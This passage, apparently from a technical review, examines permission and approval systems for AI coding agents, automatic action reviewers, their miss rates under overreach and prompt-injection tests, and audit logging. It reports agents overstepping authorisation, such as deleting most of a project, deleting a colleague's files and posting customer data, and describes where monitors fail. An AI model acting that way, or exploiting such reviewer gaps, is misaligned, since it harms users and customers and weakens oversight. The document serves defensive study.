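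They then assigned causes to each report, often more than one. The model's behaviour contributed to 168 reports, the limits of the agent's program to 218, and the user's review of actions to 105. Of those 105, 80 involved automatic approval, where the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, some of which also involved automatic approval, the prompts gave the user too little information to make a sound decision.

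One Cursor user switched off protection against deletion so that the agent could clear up duplicate files. The exception was sensible for that job, but it stayed in place afterwards, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

The study can't show how often approval fails, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without trouble, and people are more likely to report dramatic losses. An AI agent produced the first labels for 190 of the reports, and the researchers then reviewed them by hand. The 80 cases also don't prove that an approval prompt would have prevented the damage, since the user might have approved the action anyway.

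It matters whether an action can be undone. In 40 per cent of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could determine whether the data was recoverable, the user could not get all of it back. A better approval prompt would help in some of these cases, and a reliable way to restore files would also help a user who approved an action too quickly.

### Writing the rules in advance

If people tire of prompts, it seems better to let them decide once, calmly, which actions to allow before the agent starts. Yan (2026) tested this idea in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, travel and money. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user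 had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

One group approved or refused each action. A second group had an automated reviewer, which let 8 actions run and passed the other 10, including all 7 cases of overreach, to the person. The third group first wrote a policy, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

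| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Written policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The written policies blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than approval of each action and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the difference from approval of each action remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

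Part of the reason is that most of the rules left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule, and participants approved the other 133 when prompted.

A policy full of "ask" rules should block about as much overreach as asking every time. The policy group's whole shortfall came from people approving prompts more often. They received 199 prompts about overreach. If they had approved 40 per cent, like the group that decided every action, about 80 actions would have gone ahead. With the 15 allowed automatically, the total would have been 95 of 245, so the policies would have blocked 61 per cent, almost exactly the other group's rate.

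Yan's experiment doesn't establish why they did. Participants who chose "never" received no prompts for that kind of action, so those who saw prompts may have been more permissive to begin with. This can't be the full explanation, because the policy group let through more overreach even when automatic blocks are counted as refusals. Perhaps choosing "ask" already felt like a precaution, so the later prompt seemed less important, but nobody has tested that.

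Participants' earlier preferences were weak protection. In 56 of the prompts, the assistant asked to take an action that the participant had said before the task it should never take, and participants approved 24 of these anyway. Every request to read private information was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without affecting the task, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. Choosing "ask" was understandable, because participants couldn't have known in advance that all these requests would be overreach.

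The experiment had no real money or data at stake, and developers may behave differently. Yan also added participants to the policy group after random assignment had ended, although the results were similar without them. Because the automated reviewer passed every case of overreach to a person, the comparison doesn't show how well a model would do if it could block actions itself. But Claude Code has the same three kinds of rule, and a developer who sets chat posts to "ask" also postpones the decision to a time when they may be busy. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so a team can't judge such a policy by whether its users feel in control.

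### Asking at better moments

Asking about every step wears people out, and asking only at the end can let an early mistake ruin the work that follows. Salerno and colleagues describe work by Zhou and others that treats confirmation as a scheduling problem and places checks at intermediate points in a task. The 48 participants in that work preferred this to confirming only at the end. That preference doesn't show that people catch more errors, so *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring whether people detect problems, how well they intervene and what happens afterwards.

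For the checkout bug, the agent could usefully ask for approval after it has identified the cause and again just before it posts anything. The first check would save work if the agent had misread the ticket. It would also fit what developers say they want. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 per cent had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, and only 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky command. But by then the order record would already be in the model's context, so keeping it out would require a separate check before the agent queries the record.

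### Learning from earlier answers

A program could also ask for approval less often by predicting the person's answer. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied which factors influence people's decisions about sharing data. They then used the context of a request and a person's earlier choices to predict that person's next choice.

Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people also click "allow" when they are tired or in a hurry. Accuracy can also be a misleading measure of a program that predicts users' decisions. If users approve 93 per cent of prompts, a program that always predicts "allow" will be right 93 per cent of the time but never block anything. A useful predictor has to do well on the few requests that people refuse, for which it has the least data.

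Yan suggests using past answers more cautiously, by having the program detect a pattern and propose a narrow rule for the user to confirm. For example, after the user approves several posts to `checkout-fix`, the program could offer to allow posts to that channel and keep asking about others. The user still decides, and the rule covers only recipients they have already considered.

### Showing effects and allowing them to be undone

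Other proposals change what the person sees. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an interface that links a requested action to earlier ones and shows their combined consequence. In the chat post example, neither reading the order record nor writing to the channel looks alarming on its own, but the interface could show that the agent has read from a database that the channel's members can't open and is about to write to that channel.

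Salerno and colleagues want prompts to state whether an action can be reversed and to give stronger warnings when it can't. Wu and colleagues propose previews of what an action will change. They hypothesize that previews improve decisions and don't just increase confidence, but they note that this is untested.

YoloFS, a Linux file system built by Zhong and colleagues, lets an agent make most file changes before the user reviews them. It keeps the changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent can inspect what changed and return to an earlier state. The user gets a prompt during the task only when the agent tries to open something sensitive, because reading a secret cannot be undone.

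In tests of YoloFS, 11 tasks included a command with a hidden destructive side effect. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of them. In the other 3, the damage looked to the agent like part of the job, but the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded 99 per cent of the time, the same as without it, and interrupted the user less.

YoloFS works only on files, so it can't hold back a message to the chat service. For messages, the nearest equivalent is a draft, which the developer can read in full and send or delete. Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel a reversible action. A countdown would suit an edit to a ticket's label better than a chat post, which colleagues may read within seconds.

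### Comparing designs in Janus

Researchers have tested most of these designs separately, on different tasks and with different people. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) provides a common test environment for permission systems that involve the user. It runs an agent with interchangeable permission designs and evaluates the designs automatically. The researchers compared six designs in three scenarios, with three kinds of simulated user answering the prompts.

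In tests of six designs with simulated users, users' answers could greatly strengthen privacy and security, and help from a model could reduce the mental effort of deciding. No design was best in every context. Results also depended on how the simulated users behaved, including whether they tired of prompts, so a design that looks safe with a tireless user may do badly with a realistic one. One design turns a single decision into a broader rule, but Yan notes that in these tests a rule that suited one case might not fit a later one.

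Repeating a test hundreds of times would exhaust real participants, but researchers can easily do it with simulated users. However, simulated users show only the kinds of fatigue and haste that the researchers programmed into them. Yan's participants approved more overreach after writing their own rules, and a simulation would have missed this effect unless someone had thought to include it.

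## Automatic reviewers in place of the person

Claude Code and Codex can both send most approval requests to a second model instead of the developer. This automatic reviewer allows or blocks each action, and the program involves the developer only in certain cases. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature as a research preview for Team customers in March 2026. OpenAI released its equivalent, auto-review, in late April.

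OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted to offer something better than no checks at all. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI users who tired of prompts. Some switched Codex to full access, and others wrote rules that allowed every command beginning with `python`. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts switched off. A reviewer that catches most dangerous actions clearly helps these users. Anthropic concedes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that such a reviewer is arguably a step backwards for a developer who reads every prompt carefully.

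### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code first applies the user's rules, so a deny rule still blocks and an ask rule still produces a prompt. It then allows read-only actions and edits inside the project folder, with a few exceptions. Almost everything else goes to the reviewer, which Anthropic calls the classifier. Claude Code also sets aside allow rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, because otherwise the commands that could do the most damage would never reach the reviewer.

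The review has two stages. The model first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. It considers the same material again, reasoning step by step, only if its first answer is to block.

The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls apart from simple lookups, and the project's instruction file. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision. It also doesn't receive tool results, which keeps out text that a stranger may have written in a ticket. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious. Without tool results, however, the reviewer can't tell where a value came from. If the agent cancels a job by number, for example, the reviewer doesn't know whether the agent got the number from a query or made it up. Anthropic describes these limits for cases where Claude Code itself sends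 the review request. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now do the review as part of the ordinary request to the model.

After a block, the agent usually receives the name of the rule it broke and tries another approach. The developer gets a notification and can approve a retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, ordinary permission prompts return until the developer approves an action. If the agent is running unattended, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on with the task. The program also blocks an action if the reviewer gives no verdict.

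Developers can also set limits in conversation. If a developer writes "don't push", the reviewer treats that as a reason to block pushes. The reviewer finds these limits by rereading the conversation for every check, so a limit can be lost if the program shortens a long conversation and drops the message that set it. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must be guaranteed.

### Codex's auto-review

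In Codex, the agent works freely inside a sandbox, and the automatic reviewer handles only requests that would otherwise wait for a person. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists these requests: commands that need wider permissions, blocked network requests, edits outside the permitted folders, visits to new websites and some connector calls.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted somebody under manual approval, but they went to the reviewer instead, which approved 713 and refused 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

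The reviewer is itself a Codex agent with a narrower job. It receives the exact request and a shortened transcript that includes relevant tool results. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. According to OpenAI (2026), it can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones that the user has sufficiently authorised.

When the reviewer refuses an action, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same result by another route. The agent must find a materially safer alternative or ask the user. This instruction addresses a problem in Salerno and colleagues' study, where a developer couldn't tell whether Codex was working around a refusal, but it still depends on the model following it. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. The user can approve one refused action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry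 too and may refuse it again.

### Connector calls

The two products treat the checkout agent's calls differently. Claude Code's reviewer handles calls to external tools, so it would normally check the chat post. By default, Anthropic has it block messages that send sensitive details to other people, unless the user's own message authorised sharing those details with that recipient. A summary with the customer's address should therefore not reach the `engineering` channel. The reviewer can recognise an address in the message text even though it never received the order record.

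Some calls go straight to the developer instead of the reviewer. An organisation can require this for particular connector tools, and a connector's author can mark a tool as needing the user.

Codex sends a connector call to the automatic reviewer if the call would otherwise have needed a person's approval. That depends on the tool's description and its approval mode. OpenAI says Codex can ask for approval of calls marked as having side effects, and always requires it for calls marked destructive. Looking up an order has no side effects, so the customer's address may enter the agent's context without review. The chat post is more likely to be reviewed.

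Codex's reviewer can read tool results, so it may be able to see that the address came from the orders database. But this also means a second model processes the customer's data. Codex keeps the review transcripts on the developer's machine by default, which may add another copy of the order to those the agent has already made.

Some teams keep messages to colleagues out of automatic review. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails. Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, uses auto mode for all coding but returns to manual approval when Claude reviews another person's code. The article is on Anthropic's site and features satisfied customers, yet even they make this exception.

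### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Its March figure was 93 per cent. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they read a plan more critically than a request to run one command.

To find out what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do a coding task in an environment built for the study. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Auto mode also judged the same commands.

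The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also says how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so having them check everything it allowed would have added almost nothing.

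The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell as they answered more prompts, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat.

The gap is so large that auto mode would probably still do better in a fairer test, but the exact figures are a poor guide to ordinary work. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, which might have made them more careful or more eager to finish. Each saw only one dangerous prompt, and it contained a command. A connector call that sends an ordinary-looking message to the wrong people would be harder for a person or a model to recognise. People also did much better in Yan's smaller study, where those who decided on every action blocked 60 per cent of the overreach.

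The comparison also doesn't measure how often auto mode blocks legitimate actions. A reviewer that blocked every action would have scored 100 per cent, so the 89 per cent means little without that measure.

Anthropic's data from real use also favour automatic review, but they are weaker evidence. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode. If they kept manual approval for risky production work, as Anthropic advises, those sessions would contain more serious harm even if both kinds of review were equally good.

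### From an option to the default

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. Its announcement also lists the Ultra plan. Users who had set a different default kept it. Auto mode stayed opt-in on Claude Enterprise and the Claude API, and for customers using Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

Those exceptions have since ended for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), based on a check of the product on 12 November, lists auto mode as the starting mode on every plan. Manual approval is still the starting mode for unattended runs and for organisations with Anthropic's settings for US health data. In October, Anthropic also announced auto mode as the default for new sessions in most of its other Claude apps on Pro, Max and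 Team plans.

OpenAI has not made the same change. In Codex, according to OpenAI, the user is still the default reviewer.

### Error rates

In March 2026, Anthropic published results for auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff, 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company, and 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

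| | Ordinary calls wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data-leak attempts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. With the first stage alone, about one ordinary call in twelve would have failed, and developers would probably have switched the reviewer off.

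The 17 per cent miss rate, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", amounts to about nine misses in 52 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent, even if the cases were typical. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

Suppose that a team's agents make 10,000 calls and that five are dangerous. The five is invented for illustration. At Anthropic's March rates:

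wrong blocks = 9,995 × 0.004 ≈ 40

missed dangerous calls = 5 × 0.17 ≈ 0.9

The reviewer would stop about four dangerous calls and miss about one. It would also stop 40 harmless ones, so only about one block in eleven would be justified. The share is this low because dangerous calls are rare, and it would be the same for any reviewer with these error rates. Developers who find that most blocks are mistakes may start approving retries without reading them, which would bring back the old problem with prompts on a smaller scale. The risk is lower when the agent finds another way by itself, because nobody then has to decide whether to approve a retry.

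Newer figures come from attacks rather than ordinary mistakes. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode for Anthropic with artificial attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, it missed 7 per cent of Apollo's attacks, down from 12 per cent. The reviewer also improved on the attacks that Apollo had kept secret. Anthropic warns against treating the 7 per cent as a rate for real use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find failures. Anthropic didn't update the 17 per cent figure in its August announcement.

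Trębacz and colleagues give OpenAI's equivalents for April 2026:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Requests to leave the sandbox that auto-review approved | 99.1% |
| Artificial overeager actions refused | 90.3% |
| Artificial prompt-injection cases refused | 99.3% |

These figures don't show which company has the better reviewer. OpenAI tested its reviewer on artificial overeager actions, while Anthropic used ones from real sessions. OpenAI measured its approval rate on requests that users had approved, and users approve nearly everything, so some of the reviewer's refusals may have been correct. The 99.3 per cent covers three kinds of attack. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and tampering with data, the rate fell to 90.2 per cent, although they judged that most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to block.

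In a direct comparison of the two products commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each on versions from July 2026. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with auto-review.

Auto mode explains little of the zero success rate, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time against Claude models with no reviewer. In Codex, the rate was 19.03 per cent with full access, so auto-review was associated with a much larger reduction. The test used Trajectory Labs' own browser connection and left out the protections in each vendor's browser extension. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of auto-review.

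### Limits that nobody wrote down

A reviewing model has only what somebody has written down, while a developer who approves an action also knows things that never appeared in the request, such as whose files are safe to delete. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, measured how much this missing information matters.

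Researchers ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, an agent from Alibaba's Qwen team, on 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old files. The requests were harmless but often vague. One request was to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, but it didn't specify that only the user's own files were meant. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the automatic reviewer approved the proposal.

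During the tasks, Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54 per cent), Qwen Code's 28 of 35 (80 per cent) and Codex's 78 of 84 (93 per cent). The researchers then submitted the same actions again, with and without a sentence that stated the limits:

| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | 67% | 92% | 80% |
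| Out-of-scope actions approved, limits stated | 8% | 20–26% | 20% |
| Permitted actions blocked, original request | 42% | 10% | 29% |
| Permitted actions blocked, limits stated | 2% | 3% | 2% |

Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke only limits that appeared in neither the request nor any tool result. No reviewer could have known about those limits, which largely explains why these rates are much worse than Anthropic's 17 per cent. The benchmark deliberately leaves requests ambiguous, and the added sentences came from its answer key, so a developer's own instructions would probably help less. The study also didn't test attacks, and it used the version of auto mode's reviewer that Claude Code itself calls, not the one on Anthropic's servers.

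Replacing the reviewer with a stronger model from the same company did not reliably help. Giving reviewers the tool results didn't reliably help either when the limits were missing. When the limits were included, tool results cut the average miss rate across the models tested from 9 to 2 per cent. A command to cancel job 5512 doesn't show who owns the job, but an earlier tool result may. Anthropic's decision to withhold tool results therefore measurably raises the miss rate. In return, it offers protection against planted instructions, a benefit this study did not examine.

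Even when the limits were stated, Codex's reviewer sometimes approved mild breaches. In one run, it blocked all 46 actions that it rated as poorly authorised and high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated as poorly authorised and medium-risk. A company may find that balance sensible for temporary files, but probably not for customer data, where even a small action can break a promise to the customer.

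The extra sentence helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. For the checkout bug, the developer could take a few seconds to add "Post only in `checkout-fix`, and leave out the customer's details," which would give both models explicit limits to follow.

Yang and colleagues also suggest that an agent should ask when the limits are unclear, but auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions.

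### Objections and the vendors' replies

Critics can fairly complain that the rules are hard to know. They are written in ordinary language for a model to interpret, so a developer can't predict every decision from reading them. The rules also change. In March, Anthropic listed pushing code directly to a project's main branch among the actions that auto mode blocks, but by November auto mode allowed it by default, with checks on what the push contains. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* shows that, for part of 2026, most sessions displayed only "Blocked by classifier" as the reason for a refusal.

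Both vendors publish their rules. A Claude Code command prints the full list, and most refusals now name the rule involved. OpenAI's reviewer policy is open source. Publishing the rules makes them easier to inspect, but the model still judges whether a particular call breaks one. Michael and Roesner found that users of the Claude chatbot could not easily see when a model had approved an action for them.

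The reviewer also takes some control from the user. When Michael and Roesner tested Codex, users had to accept the reviewer for every tool or for none. OpenAI replies that users can write their own policy for the reviewer, within limits set by their employer. Anthropic offers more settings. Users can list trusted services, describe actions that the reviewer should block unless the user clearly asks for them, and describe others that it should never approve. By default, it never approves sending private data outside, so a developer who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

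These descriptions are also instructions to a model. A developer who wants to see every chat post before it is sent is better off with an ask rule, which the program applies before the reviewer runs.

Another worry is that an automatic reviewer's mistakes affect everyone who uses it. Developers make different mistakes, and one may notice what another missed, but a model that consistently misjudges some kind of connector call may do so at every company at the same time. A reviewer's decisions can also vary between runs. Claude Code's reviewer approved 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions when Yang and colleagues repeated the test. This variation is a problem for a company that wants the same call to get the same answer.

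The same concentration makes repairs faster. When Apollo found weaknesses, Anthropic could strengthen the reviewer for all its users, which would not be possible if the reviewers were a thousand tired developers. Anthropic can also turn auto mode off from its own servers. However, its customers have to rely on the company to find the errors first.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that the reviewer is better than constant prompts, but points to the 11 per cent of dangerous commands it missed in Anthropic's test. Willison wants more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results and prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. The vendors don't really disagree, since OpenAI says auto-review should complement a well-designed sandbox and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

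## Administrator controls and activity logs

A developer who shares Willison's preference can simply leave the orders database unconnected. At the shop in the checkout example, this protects customers only if every developer does the same, so an administrator may want to decide for all of them. An organisation can set rules at five points:

| What the organisation decides | A rule the shop might set | What the rule leaves open |
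|---|---|---|
| Connectors | Only the tracker, error monitor, database and chat | Command-line tools that reach the same services |
| Tools | `post_message` on, `delete_message` off | Which channel receives the message |
| Accounts | Work accounts only | How much the work account can open |
| Network addresses | Only those on a list | What the agent sends to them |
| Approval and sandbox modes | No full access | Which calls the remaining modes let through |

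Administrators can make each rule a default, which developers may change, or a requirement, which they can't. If approval of chat posts is only a default, a developer near a deadline can switch it off, and a customer whose address ends up in the channel has no say. Requirements suit cases like this, where the developer saves time but someone else bears the harm. But if the shop bans the chat connector altogether, developers may turn to command-line tools, which are harder to supervise.

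### How OpenAI runs Codex internally

In May 2026, OpenAI described how it manages Codex for its own staff. Its sample settings are in two files, shortened here:

```toml
# requirements.toml
allowed_sandbox_modes = ["read-only", "workspace-write"]
allowed_web_search_modes = ["cached"]

# config.toml
approvals_reviewer = "auto_review"
forced_login_method = "chatgpt"
```

Users can't override the requirements. The first excludes full access, the mode some Codex users had chosen to avoid approval prompts. The second limits the agent to copies of web pages in OpenAI's cache, so a website's owner presumably receives no request from the agent.

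The sample puts the sign-in restriction and the logging settings in `config.toml`. OpenAI also supports managed settings through macOS, but it promises only that requirements cannot be overridden. A company that copies the sample should therefore check whether its developers can edit those lines.

The sign-in restriction limits Codex to OpenAI's own enterprise workspace, so the workspace's controls apply to Codex and its activity logs are available there. A similar rule at the shop would stop a developer from using a personal plan with different terms for training and retention. Such a rule covers the account that runs the agent, but not the accounts its connectors use. Enterprise-managed authorization can cover those accounts when the connector supports it.

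OpenAI's network policy lets Codex reach expected addresses, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The sample policy allows OpenAI's domains and a Microsoft sign-in address, and blocks pastebin.com, a site for publishing text. A fixed list of addresses like this one doesn't filter requests by their content. It also probably has no effect on a vendor-hosted connector, because the connector contacts the tracker from the vendor's servers.

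Some commands can run outside the sandbox without approval. The sample includes viewing pull requests on GitHub and reading the logs of programs on a company's servers. Neither changes anything, but the logs may contain customer data, so allowing commands just because they do no damage can still bring personal information into the agent's context.

OpenAI can vary the settings by team or environment while keeping a common baseline. The settings apply to Codex in the desktop app, the terminal and the code editor. OpenAI gives no figures for the mistakes or leaks they prevented.

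OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes a narrower control for workspace agents, which staff build inside ChatGPT. An agent's builder can restrict the values the agent may pass to an application. A builder at the shop could presumably limit chat posts to `checkout-fix`, much as a Progent rule would. But builders set these constraints for each agent individually, so the shop can't assume that every agent has them.

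### Mistral's controls by team and tool

The French company Mistral lets administrators set different connector rules for each team. Mistral's *Bringing more control over your connectors* (2026) gives the example of a finance workspace that can access internal data but not the open web, while engineering gets developer tools and internet access. Blocking the open web for finance removes one route by which private data could leave.

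Administrators can also switch off individual tools for one workspace or the whole organisation. For example, they might block `delete_file`, or every tool that writes data, and leave the connector's other tools on. The application's own permissions still apply, so administrators can't grant an operation that the account isn't allowed to perform.

The same rules apply in Vibe Code, Mistral's coding agent. Developers choose from the workspace connectors that administrators approved and from local MCP servers. Mistral doesn't describe an approval step for local servers, so a company that wants a complete list of permitted connectors should also check how to control those servers.

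One connector can also hold several accounts, such as a personal and a work account. The user sets a default and can switch accounts for each task. This avoids setting up a second connector, but makes it easier for an agent to put the shop's data in a personal account by mistake.

A company can create a key for automated jobs that gives access to only a workspace's shared connectors, or to its private ones as well. Combined with a service account, the key lets a nightly job run under its own identity rather than its author's. The company then needs a separate record of who set up the job and why.

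### Claude Code, Copilot and fixed permission tiers

A company that uses several coding agents has to express its rules in each product's format. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, compares how products treat the files that define an agent and its tools:

| Product | How the file lists permitted tools | Enforcement of that list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Names separated by commas | Claude Code rejects tools outside the list and can run checks before each call |
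| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | A structured list | None at this level |
| Codex | No format for this | None at this level |

On this evidence, a company can use such a file as a limit in Claude Code but shouldn't rely on it in Copilot. The comparison is approximate and omits some administrator controls. The table shows no enforcement for Codex, for example, but OpenAI enforces its requirements through a separate file. Copilot may also have organisation-wide controls that the comparison leaves out.

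Madatha's own system, Rel(AI)Build, keeps one approved definition of each agent and converts it for seven products. Every agent belongs to one of five fixed tiers:

| Tier | Intended work | Files | Shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readonly | Exploring and reviewing | Read | No |
| Scribe | Writing documentation and similar files | Read, and write in named folders | No |
| Operations | Version control and deployment | Read and write | Yes |
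| Specialist | Coding and analysis | Read and write | Yes |
| Orchestrator | Coordinating other agents | Unrestricted | Yes |

Ordinary code checks an agent's tier when someone installs or converts its definition. If a scribe's definition includes shell access, the conversion fails, and no model can get an exception. A separate list of forbidden commands applies to every tier, including the orchestrator.

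Fixed tiers are easy for an administrator to understand and audit, but they are based on the agent's job rather than its current task. An agent that can fix the checkout bug needs to edit code and run tests, so it would be a specialist, and it would keep that tier even when somebody asked it only to explain an error message. The tier also doesn't determine which order the agent may open, and its enforcement depends on the product that runs the agent.

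Madatha tested whether the checks work as designed. All 237 agent definitions in the test set converted cleanly. The system caught all the violations Madatha had constructed for the checks to detect: 10 altered files, 15 definitions with excessive permissions and 20 forbidden commands. Madatha stresses that these results do not measure effectiveness in real use.

The same paper surveys 10,008 public GitHub repositories. Only 31 of 6,145 agent configuration files, about 0.5 per cent, declared permission limits, compared with 33 per cent of automated workflow files. Madatha treats this result as only a rough indication because the software that searched for the declarations was unreliable. The 0.5 per cent figure also excludes limits set elsewhere, such as in OpenAI's managed requirements.

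The paper's main finding is that agent configurations spread between organisations as unacknowledged copies. Its evidence is that 10.1 per cent of the files were exact duplicates. But about four-fifths of all the files counted were ordinary workflow files, so the percentage doesn't show how often people copy agent configurations in particular.

### Reconstructing who authorised the chat post

Suppose the agent did post the customer's address in the `engineering` channel, and the customer complains. The shop wants to know who authorised the message. It needs six pieces of information, which may be in different systems:

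| Information | Where the shop might find it | Entry for the chat post |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Agent's log | Ana asks for a fix to ticket 4412 |
| Tool call | Agent's log | `post_message` to `engineering`, with the text |
| Approval decision | Agent's log | Allowed under a session rule that Ana accepted at 10:05 |
| Identity used | Agent's or connector's log | Ana's chat account, through the agent's app |
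| Result | Agent's log | Posted as message 9051 |
| Application's own record | Chat service | Message 9051 from Ana's account at 14:32 |

The message number connects the agent's log to the chat service's record. Without it, an investigator has to match entries by time, which is unreliable when several agents post within the same minute.

These entries show that the message depended on several permissions. An administrator made the chat tool available. Ana connected her account and, at 10:05, accepted a rule that covered later messages. She never asked the agent to share an address, and nobody reviewed the text before the agent sent it. A log entry that said only "approved" would not show whether Ana had read this message or only allowed an earlier one. The entry should name the person, rule or automatic reviewer that allowed the message.

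Codex can export much of this information, including prompts, tool results, MCP server use, and decisions about approvals and network access. When OpenAI's security software flags unusual activity on a machine, an AI triage agent reads the related Codex logs, and its findings go to the security team. The security software records that a process started or a file changed, and the Codex logs help explain why. For a chat post, the shop also needs the chat service's record, because the important change happened on that service's machines.

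Even a complete log can overstate a person's role, because it can show that they clicked to approve an action but not that they understood what they were allowing. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that approval fatigue weakens non-repudiation, the ability to prove that someone took or approved an action.

### Where a shared account breaks the chain

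Now suppose that Ana's agent, Ben's agent and a nightly job all post through one account named `dev-bot`. The two logs might contain these entries:

```text
agent log: 14:32  user=ana      call=post_message  result=msg-9051
chat log:  14:32  user=dev-bot  channel=engineering  id=msg-9051
```

The shop can still trace the message to Ana if it has both entries. The chat service recorded only `dev-bot`, so only the agent's log links the message to Ana. If Ana's program didn't export its log, or left out the result, the shop couldn't tell from the chat record whether the message came from Ana's agent, Ben's agent or the nightly job.

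NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system operating it. The shop could then identify both the agent and Ana from its records.

A successful sign-in can't replace these records. Fowler (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s Fotis Chantzis on why identity protocols weren’t designed for agents* that authentication assumes a system can verify an identity once and trust it for a set period. The sign-in behind `dev-bot` therefore doesn't show which task led to the message.

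*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running scientific computations on shared machines. The system avoids shared accounts by issuing each user a new credential at the start of a session. Every job carries that user's identity, whichever of several coding agents submitted it. Because the agent and the user share this identity, it doesn't show which of them submitted a job. The system was evaluated only through case studies, which show that its parts work as designed but don't measure whether investigators trace mistakes more accurately.

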